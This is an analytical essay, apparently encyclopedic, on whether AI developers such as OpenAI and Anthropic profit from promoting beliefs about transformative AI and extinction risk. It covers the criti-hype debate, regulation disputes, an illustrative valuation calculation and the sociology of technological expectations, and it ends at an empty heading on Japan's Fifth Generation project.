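# Incentives for AI Developers to Promote Beliefs about Transformative AI

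## What do AI developers claim, and what could they gain by it?

AI developers are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their executives and researchers often say that the technology will soon transform the world, and some add that it could kill everyone. Critics have replied for several years that such talk is good for business because it impresses investors, attracts recruits and gets policymakers to listen to the speakers. People on both sides often mix up questions about money, honesty and what AI can do, using evidence about one to answer another.

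### Terms

The broadest term in the debate is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, and wanted a term that did not depend on machines resembling people. Under his more detailed definition, a system would qualify if it could do all the work of the scientists behind some other world-changing technology, or most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers. A great enough advance in surveillance or autonomous weapons would also qualify. Other writers define the term more narrowly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) limits it to AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable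 task and could therefore automate all labour.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% with tests that psychologists built for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a whole table of such definitions, partly on the ground that a definition should be measurable. Because the term is vague, an executive can announce that AGI is close without committing the company to anything an outsider could check.

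The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, used the stronger term "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A survey of AI researchers that the blogger Scott Alexander cites used the similar phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

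### The companies and their money

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to fall back on. Both sell subscriptions and charge other firms to use their models, and both have raised large sums from investors to buy computing power that may later bring in income. By September 2026, each was preparing an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, described both companies as eyeing trillion-dollar offerings. For comparison, Karnofsky noted in 2016 that funders had committed $1 billion to the newly founded OpenAI.

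Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind for $500 million and pays for its AI largely out of advertising and cloud computing. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also relies on advertising. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been funded by private investors and Musk's other businesses. Nvidia sells most of the chips on which these companies train their models, so it profits from the building boom regardless of which developer succeeds.

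Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic pay largely for earnings that do not exist yet, so the price of a stake depends directly on what they believe about future AI. Serazio calls the industry "a giant market wager on life in the future" and concludes that it must also be a continuous sales pitch. The pressure to promote such beliefs should be weaker at Google and Meta, which would still have advertising revenue if the wager failed.

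### Four kinds of claim

Developers' claims about the future fall roughly into four kinds, and each could bring its own reward.

One claim developers make is that highly capable AI is near. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about what an AI "swarm" could do "in six to 12 months". A short timeline matters to investors, who want their money back within a limited time, and to recruits who want to be there when such AI arrives.

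Another claim is that AI will bring abundance. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Jones (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in October 2026 as promising "Universal extreme wealth for everybody", which he interpreted as "lend me money". The promise may also make the public more patient with data centres and lost jobs.

Some AI developers also warn of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Such a warning contains a claim of the first kind, because fearing extinction by AI within ten years requires expecting extremely powerful AI in that time. A listener may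 remember that AI is expected to become powerful but discount the danger.

The last claim is that a rival country may develop transformative AI first. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each on a mission to "outpace the development progress of Chinese AI companies", in a race that the Trump administration was keen to win. A company that presents its commercial race as a national one gives the government a reason to help, or at least not to interfere. Developers can also use the claim to explain why they would keep building AI if they believed the warnings of catastrophe. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), summarised this argument as "The risk is the justification", meaning that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will.

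### Three propositions

The accusation against the developers usually runs three propositions together:

- The belief pays: developers gain when other people expect transformative AI.
- The pay shapes what they say: without the gain they would say something different, or say it less often.
- What they say is false.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will leak before winter. If she believes him, he gets the job, so he gains from her belief. He may have told his mother the same thing about her roof and charged her nothing, in which case the money did not shape what he said. Whether the rafters are rotten is a separate question. A slow month might tempt him to mention real damage that he would normally let pass. Or he might honestly mistake an old stain for a new one, and be wrong for reasons unrelated to money.

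The pay can change how much the homeowner should trust the roofer's report. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her roof is rotten. If the roofer reports rot in nine of ten rotten roofs and one of ten sound ones, his report of rot should raise her estimate to 90%. If the prospect of work leads him to report rot in eight of ten sound roofs instead of one, the same report should raise it to only about 53%. She has then learned almost nothing from him, but that does not mean the roof is sound, so her sensible next step is to look at the rafters or pay a surveyor who does not sell roofs.

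Several commentators on the AI dispute distinguish the propositions. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, holds that researchers who warn of doom are sincere, but that their warnings still feed another cycle of marketing and the public should not believe them. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real while the warnings serve as marketing, "intentional or not". The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030 but treats it as useful evidence of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. Each of these positions is internally consistent, which is some evidence that the propositions are separate.

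### How an incentive can act

If pay shapes what developers say, it can do so in more than one way. The crudest is lying for profit. Karpf suspects the chief executives of something close to this. He expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever serves their immediate interest, but he thinks the researchers below them are sincere.

Selection can lead people at an AI company to make the same claims about AGI even if they are all honest. Companies founded to build AGI attract people who already expect it, investors fund the founders with the boldest expectations, and sceptics work elsewhere. Karpf describes something like this when he writes that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and that its members have talked themselves into the same conclusions. Karnofsky noticed the problem on a smaller scale in 2016.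 He worried that researchers who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, and he admitted that his three main technical advisers were close friends and not a representative sample. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic.

Motivated belief is sincere belief that a person holds partly because it is rewarding. A researcher whose salary, shares and sense of importance all depend on AI being momentous has reasons to find the arguments for that view convincing, and may never notice that those reasons influence their judgment. Karpf accuses each chief executive of this kind of belief when he says that each "has convinced himself" that humanity's fate depends on his company winning the race.

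The mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outside. Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that an AI company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Believers may get promoted, or people with more shares may find the technology more impressive. Senior staff may also know more, in which case the pattern would be evidence for the warnings. Dates and private papers can help distinguish the mechanisms. A liar should talk differently in private, someone selected for a belief should have held it before taking the job, and a motivated believer's opinions should drift as their stake grows.

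### The accusation since 2021

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, supplied the term for this accusation, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", and complained about critics who accept the boosters' picture of extraordinary change but call the change bad instead of good. "It's as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. AI was one of several examples, along with self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies. Horning's *The postman always rings twice* recalls another example, in which people who warned that targeted advertisements control users' minds were repeating the advertising industry's own dubious boast.

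Vinsel was writing about journalists and grant-funded academics. In his account, sellers exaggerate, and critics with no connection to them repeat the exaggerations. The accusation that developers themselves spread fear to sell their products is different and needs more evidence.

That charge became common in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* criticised Vinsel's original target, the press, for repeating the letter's dramatic claims uncritically. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised OpenAI instead. She collected Altman's frightening remarks, explained them with the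 line "The paranoia is the marketing", and argued that a machine that might become superintelligent is just what appeals to investors and future employees. The letter itself fitted this theory badly, since executives of the major AI companies had not backed it. Musk did back it, and reports soon followed that he was also backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign the next statement, but no leader of Meta signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May 2023. Its one sentence declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Unlike the March letter, the statement asked nobody to stop anything, so it committed the signatories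 to little. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported two suspicions about it. The columnist Brian Merchant had already argued that doomsaying served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered about a link to executives' calls for regulation; Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then were included when legislators wrote them.

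The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Within days, his post had passed 150 million views, Anthropic colleagues had publicly backed it, and a senior Pentagon official had dismissed it.

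Critics soon revived both suspicions of 2023. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories generate press and impress potential investors. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) saw the more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it. In October, the former Google and Facebook investor McNamee (2026) wrote in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* that the real threat was to financial stability. Some critics had also become less inclined to doubt that the warnings were sincere. Seymour adopted Vinsel's term and called the warnings a sales pitch, but he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

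Some writers doubt that AI companies benefit from promoting beliefs about transformative AI. Howell, a critic of the industry, observed that companies planning to list at more than a trillion dollars had "rubbished their own product", the opposite of what anyone would expect, and attributed this to desperation. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considered three motives the companies are accused of having: hyping the product, distracting from present harms and capturing the regulators. He rejected all three and added that such plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb".

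## Why would companies that disagree about regulation gain from the same belief?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for AI development to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, would not join them. He wrote that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and could do so by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But he did not dispute that AI would become extraordinarily capable. According to the news site Semafor, he had argued in The Wall Street Journal in July that "superintelligence" should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom".

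According to the shared-interest argument, developers on both sides of the regulation debate gain when the public believes in transformative AI. If that is right, a company that opposes safety rules may have as much reason to promote the belief as one that asks for them.

### The steps of the argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gave one of the fullest versions in 2025, in a chapter on what it calls the mythology of AGI. Put into steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

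1. Most of a leading developer's value lies in AI that does not exist yet.
2. Nobody outside the company can examine that future AI, so investors and officials act on how likely they think it is.
3. Promises and warnings both make it seem more likely.
4. The money and official help that follow are worth more to the developer than any restrictions that follow.
5. A developer therefore gains as the belief spreads, whichever rules it wants.

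The first step applies much better to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Google, which could survive on advertising revenue. For the third, the institute points to OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which described in one sentence how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much it could damage it. The institute concludes that AI's boosters and the people who warn of existential risk both reinforce the belief that the technology is supremely capable. It adds that the warnings may draw attention to AI, much as a failed attempt at censorship draws attention to what the censor dislikes. But these are examples of rhetoric, and the institute does not measure how listeners interpret it. Someone who hears that a chatbot's successor might end civilisation could conclude either that the technology is powerful or that the speaker has poor judgment.

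The fourth step depends on an uncertain judgment about how large the effects are, and most of the disagreement is about that judgment. The argument supports only the claim that developers benefit from the belief, which could be true even if they are sincere and right.

Developers gain most from the belief if it includes the view that AI will advance through more data and computing power. They have improved their models largely this way, and the AI Now Institute argues that pursuing AGI by this route entrenches the few companies that already control those resources. An expectation that AGI would come from a new idea in a university department would be just as momentous, but it would raise the price of OpenAI's shares much less.

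### Powerful and dangerous

People who talk about belief in transformative AI usually mean both that AI will be very powerful and that it will be dangerous unless somebody restricts it. All developers can gain from the first belief because they sell that power. They disagree about the second because danger is the usual reason for restrictions, which hurt some companies more than others.

A warning that AI could cause extinction presupposes that AI will be very capable, so if listeners take the warning seriously, it also spreads belief in that capability. A promise of abundance doesn't have to frighten anyone, since many people expect very capable AI without expecting a catastrophe.

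President Donald Trump has openly accepted that AI is powerful while rejecting the idea that it is dangerous. In September 2026, he said the US government would call the technology "super intelligence" in official communications, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026). That same month, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" in a post quoted in Hong's *Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (2026).

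### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company would be worth an extra $5 trillion if transformative AI arrives. Investors who put the chance of that at 5% should value the prospect at $250 billion. If they raise their estimate to 15%, they should value it at $750 billion. The owners gain $500 billion even though the company has built nothing new.

A safety rule might cost the company 5% of the $5 trillion prize, or $250 billion, perhaps by delaying each model for months of testing. The company bears this cost only if the prize arrives, which investors think has a 15% chance, so the expected cost is $37.5 billion. If the rule passes, two such companies, one that supported it and one that opposed it, are each still $462.5 billion better off than before the belief spread. They can therefore fight bitterly over the $37.5 billion even though both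 gain from the belief.

The belief may also frighten voters into demanding a ban that makes the prize worthless. Let *q* be the probability of a ban, and assume that it was zero before the belief spread and doesn't depend on whether transformative AI is feasible. The prospect is then worth $750 billion × (1 − *q*), so the owners break even with the original $250 billion when *q* is two thirds. If the 5% rule is also in force, they break even when *q* is about 65%.

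| What investors expect | Value of the prospect | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of transformative AI | $250 billion | none |
| 15% chance | $750 billion | +$500 billion |
| 15% chance, with the rule | $712.5 billion | +$462.5 billion |
| 15% chance, with the rule and a one-in-three chance of a ban | $475 billion | +$225 billion |
| 15% chance, no rule, two-in-three chance of a ban | $250 billion | none |

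If the probability of transformative AI rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and a rule costs a share *c* of the prize, the owners gain as long as *p*₁ × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*) is greater than *p*₀.

The break-even point depends heavily on investors' initial estimate. If their estimate rises from 60% to 70%, the owners gain the same $500 billion, but a one-in-seven chance of a ban would cancel that gain because they have $3.5 trillion to lose. A company whose investors are already convinced therefore has much less reason to risk frightening the public than one that still has to convince them. If so, the incentive to take that risk should have weakened for OpenAI and Anthropic as they approached their trillion-dollar share offerings.

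Two simplifications make the incentive look stronger than it probably is. The calculation gives the $5 trillion to one particular company, when a rival might win it instead. It also ignores that a statement that raises belief in transformative AI raises the value of every developer, which gives each company some reason to leave such statements to the others. Market data would be needed to tell whether investors react this way.

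There is also some doubt about whether AGI would bring developers these profits. *AGI Hype: Why Industry Benefits from Existential Policy Focus* considers four cases, according to whether AGI arrives and whether governments aim their policies at AGI or at ordinary AI. If AGI does arrive, the essay calls the effect on the industry unclear, since today's business models would probably stop making sense. The only clearly good case for the industry is that governments prepare for AGI and it never comes, which leaves companies free to sell ordinary AI under loose rules. On this view, developers profit most if the belief in AGI turns out to be false, although the owners in the calculation above receive the $5 trillion only if it turns out to be true. The essay gives no figures to support its judgments about who would gain. One commenter replied that even if AGI forecasts did serve mainly as hype,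 this would not change his own forecast that AGI was imminent.

### One premise, opposite demands

People who believe that AI will be very powerful can still disagree about policy. In 2026, people used this belief to justify at least three incompatible demands.

Some companies favored strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the July petition in which, Semafor reported, 1,224 AI workers called for regulation to "pace the frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that labs making such demands wanted the government to hold everyone to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. In terms of the calculation, a company might forfeit the whole prize by slowing down alone, but 5% of it by slowing down together with its rivals.

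The leaders who favoured a slowdown disagreed about who should supervise the labs. Huamani reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops inside each lab. Hassabis preferred a standards body modelled on American brokers' self-regulatory body, probably with industry funding. Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to inspect one another's new models. Altman stressed that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to "a handful of entities". Such arrangements could also help the companies that design them, which is the concern of the literature on regulatory capture.

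Others concluded that the United States should regulate lightly and win the race, because if AI is decisive, a rival that gets it first would have the advantage. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe feed this reasoning by making AI look like a weapon that the United States must keep from China, and it cites increasingly aggressive export controls as a result. *AGI Hype* similarly argues that fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but that governments then give safety a low priority because they regard AGI as a strategic asset. Persuading officials that AI is dangerous can therefore lead to the opposite of the policy a campaigner wanted.

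A third demand was for public money, for which the AI Now Institute cites a precedent from the 1980s. The Reagan administration launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances in AI, partly to gain new military capabilities and partly from anxiety that Japan would dominate the field. The programme spent a billion dollars of taxpayers' money and missed its own goals. The researchers and contractors still got paid, so they could profit from the belief even if it was false.

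### What the belief can cost

Believers can also turn against the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column published two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, described the labs as "in full panic" and afraid above all that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused them of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails.

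A shutdown would be the worst of these costs. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so the probability of a ban looked far below the break-even level of two thirds, at least in the near term. But if a ban also closed an existing business worth $500 billion, the break-even probability in the example would fall to 40%.

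Companies can gain from the belief before it leads to regulation, because investors will pay more for shares as soon as they hold it, while legislators may need years to act on it. Congress had done little to restrain the industry by September 2026. An early shareholder can sell at a profit before a ban takes effect, and later owners would bear the losses.

The government might instead take a share of the companies, and it could want one because it believes AI will be powerful, even if it doesn't believe AI is dangerous. Adam Thierer observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for central control or state ownership, and that advocates appeal to jobs and wealth-sharing as well as safety. Trump, who dismisses the idea of an AI catastrophe as a hoax,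 said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues from the danger, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that society could not leave in the hands of oligarchs.

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public commission would use the voting rights from those shares to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to a press release from his office.

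Even such a tax would not always cancel the gain from belief. Suppose the company in the example also has an ordinary business worth $100 billion. The belief raises the company's total value from $350 billion to $850 billion, so if the state takes half, the owners keep $425 billion and still gain. If the ordinary business were worth $1 trillion, the owners would go from $1.25 trillion to $875 billion. They break even when the ordinary business is worth $250 billion, so a company whose value comes mostly from its prospects can take much more political risk than one with a large ordinary business to lose.

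The belief that AI will be powerful can cause a backlash even if nobody mentions extinction. Axios notes that until September 2026 most hostility to AI concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. A promise that AI will do most human work excites shareholders but worries people whose jobs it could take, such as accountants. Developers would do best if investors believed AI was powerful while voters ignored its dangers and the disruption it causes, but both groups read the same posts.

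### Nvidia and others with different interests

Nvidia, which sells the chips, also gains from the belief that AI is powerful, but not from the belief that it is dangerous. "This is the industrial revolution," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a podcast that Roytburg (2025) covered in *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears*. He predicted that OpenAI would be the first "multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company", at a time when Altman and Zuckerberg were conceding that AI might be in a bubble. The comparison puts Huang among the believers in transformative AI, though he rejects some of what other believers say about its power. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to expect AI to destroy half of American jobs or to end humanity.

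Huang complained repeatedly in 2026 that warnings of catastrophe were bad for business and for the country. In January he said that people who talk constantly about the end of the world were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). He was milder in March, when he was asked how Anthropic could have handled its dispute with the Pentagon better. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By May he was accusing some chief executives of a "God complex" and arguing that their warnings could create shortages of critical workers, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026).

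Huang also suspected somebody was making money out of the fear. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". On 10 September he told investors at a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry had new products on the way. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Later that month he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said Altman and Amodei must have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings, but added that he did not know their motives. In Berlin in October he called such warnings "made up" and "cheap".

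Huang complains both that fear drives money away and that it creates demand, and both can be true of different products. A hospital that worries about rogue AI may postpone buying an AI system and spend the money on security software. Nvidia can sell to either market. On 28 September, eighteen days after the remarks at Goldman Sachs, it launched a platform for keeping AI agents under control. Hong points out that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips.

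Huang's opinion is some evidence against the fourth step of the shared-interest argument. He supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, knows the investors well, and thinks that talk of doom costs the industry money. But he has an interest in saying so, because he wants no new laws and fewer restrictions mean more chip sales. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Gordon's description would apply equally to Amodei if "optimist" were changed to "pessimist", and Huang's "0%" deserves the same discount for self-interest as Amodei's warnings.

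Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have more to fear from the belief that AI is dangerous. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after a failed test, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot get them back. A rule that reduces the prize by 5% for closed developers could therefore prohibit open developers from publishing their models at all. In the worked example, a company that would certainly face the rule stops gaining from the belief when the rule reduces its prize by two thirds, and a ban on publishing powerful models might well do that.

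The belief that AI is powerful can by itself hurt open developers too, if they are Chinese. In July 2026 the US government was deciding what to do about strong open models from China, Axios reported. The White House's top science official accused the start-up Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions against firms that did this on an industrial scale. Officials would be unlikely to respond this way if they thought AI was a passing fashion.

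Companies that sell ordinary AI products need customers to believe a more modest claim, that AI is useful now. For example, a customer who expects AGI in two years has a reason not to sign a five-year contract for software that reads invoices, and an investor with the same expectation may conclude that a general model will soon read invoices for almost nothing. The firm selling the software may still benefit from some of the excitement, since it can market its product as AI. But a promise of superintelligence does not obviously help it sell to the average manager, who, according to Axios, uses AI mainly as a search engine and to write better emails, and does not understand the hype.

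Many people in the dispute over regulation do not hold the belief. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that the vast majority of those who oppose the "doomers" are sceptical of AI's power. Some expect the bubble to burst, and others see AI as just the latest product of the Silicon Valley hype cycle and are cheerful about it. The shared-interest argument may describe Amodei and Zuckerberg well, but it does not show that everyone who opposes safety rules is secretly on the same side as the people who want them.

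### Did campaigners strengthen the companies?

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that companies also gain when independent campaigners promote the belief. The campaigners wanted to slow AI down, he says, but sped it up by proclaiming that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would soon change the world. This gave the companies "essentially free publicity". In his account, the companies became enormously wealthy on a promise they had not delivered, and the White House came to think that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

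Marcus built on an essay by the writer Casey Mock, who complained that campaigners had not considered what the people running the US government would do with something supposedly so important. Marcus's main example is the Pentagon. Amodei resisted letting it use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then turned to Altman, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype.

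An essay in Salon (2024) made an earlier version of the charge, which was more concrete because money and founders are easier to trace than publicity. The essay asked why people who feared that AGI would kill everyone had funded, and in some cases founded, the companies racing to build it. Amodei, formerly one of Karnofsky's advisers, is an obvious case.

The claim about publicity is harder to establish. Marcus does not try to separate the campaigners' influence from the companies' own promotion, or from the effect of millions of people trying ChatGPT and deciding for themselves. In his Pentagon example, if belief in AI's importance made the government want the technology for itself, that belief helped OpenAI gain a contract but gave Anthropic a powerful enemy. Marcus even writes that governments have taken the technology "by force", which companies usually would not want their publicity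 to encourage.

The events of September 2026 also count against Marcus. Axios reported that when Coxon's warning spread, countless members of Congress called for new regulation and the labs panicked. Marcus could answer, correctly so far, that the money arrived years earlier and regulation has yet to follow. His case looks stronger for the years before 2026, when investors responded to the alarm but few legislators did.

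Marcus also assumes that the campaigners oversold AI. His evidence is a list of the models' failures reprinted from an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, which is old for a technology that changes this quickly. If the campaigners were roughly right about how powerful AI would become, they didn't oversell it, and it is hard to see how they could have asked for restrictions without explaining what the restrictions were for. Marcus would have preferred calmer predictions, but those would have been better only if they were also more accurate.

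## How do claims about future AI attract money and people?

Marcus's complaint that AI companies grew rich on a promise they had not kept would fit most new technologies at some stage. Developers have to spend money before they have anything to sell, so they raise it by describing what they expect to build. Brown and Michael (2003) pointed out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that ventures in science and technology depend especially on such promises before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful.

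### How a promise becomes an obligation

A central idea in the sociology of expectations is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente (1993) argued this in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, using the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as one example. He later co-wrote the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

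*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a promise about a technology leads to a funded project. The promise starts as a vague picture of a possible world. People who take it seriously work out what the technology would have to do, and those functions define a "protected space" in which a funded project can pursue them. The cycle then repeats, and each round may or may not narrow the gap between the promise and the technology.

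Suppose a chemist tells a ministry that a new battery could triple the range of electric cars. The ministry pays for a laboratory and writes the tripled range into the grant as a target. Carmakers hear about the grant and open their own laboratories in case a rival builds the battery first. The chemist can no longer quietly drop the idea, and when the money runs low, she has to make a further promise to get more.

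Borup and Konrad note that expectations can also collapse, as they did in information technology and biotechnology, and that they sometimes return almost unchanged. *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* argues that founders are especially vulnerable to this because the story that wins them support hides how uncertain the venture is, so they will probably disappoint the people who believed it.

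### The loop in AI

AI developers' promises attract capital, which buys computing power. That computing power helps produce better models, which support bolder promises. According to an account by Altman that Merchant (2024) quotes in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's leaders estimated in early 2017 how much computing power AGI might require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced another $10 billion in January 2023, much of it apparently as credit for computing power on Microsoft's own cloud.

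In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that a language model's "loss", which is lower the better the model predicts text, fell smoothly as they used more computing power, *C*, for training. The loss was roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so ten times the computing power cut it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. Small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability, and better methods reduce the computing power needed. But a company that relies on computing power alone needs far more money for each new round than for the last, so it has to persuade investors of bigger claims about future AI.

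Anthropic's business was booming in October 2026, but "so are its commitments", wrote Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, an article on the prospectus for its share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, based on the same prospectus. Anthropic has thus committed to spending more than five times what it has ever raised, which it can do only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep paying. In Mowshowitz's reading, its core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The business now requires a speculative forecast to come true, which fits the pattern Van Lente described.

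Forecasts about AI can help make themselves come true, though less directly than a rumour that a bank will fail, which can cause the failure by itself. Investors who believed that models would improve paid for the computers and researchers that improved them. But their belief could not change how much a given amount of computing power would improve the models, or whether enough improvement would add up to AGI. An executive's forecast may therefore be hype when it is made, because the evidence does not yet support it, and still turn out to be right because it attracted the money for the work.

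Very open-ended promises can also delay their own fulfilment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, where such promises persuaded policymakers but companies hesitated to invest because nobody had specified what customers would want. AI developers largely escaped this problem with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users by February 2023, about two months after its release.

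In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), the physicist and data scientist Savannah Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which funders are generous but want quick returns, so researchers overstate how fast and original their work is and play down its safety problems. One of her examples is Elon Musk's 2015 remark that self-driving was almost "a solved problem". Waymo, a sister company of Google, has since launched driverless taxis in several American cities, but years later than such remarks implied. An investor who believed Musk's timeline could have lost money even though the technology eventually worked.

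### Japan's Fifth Generation project

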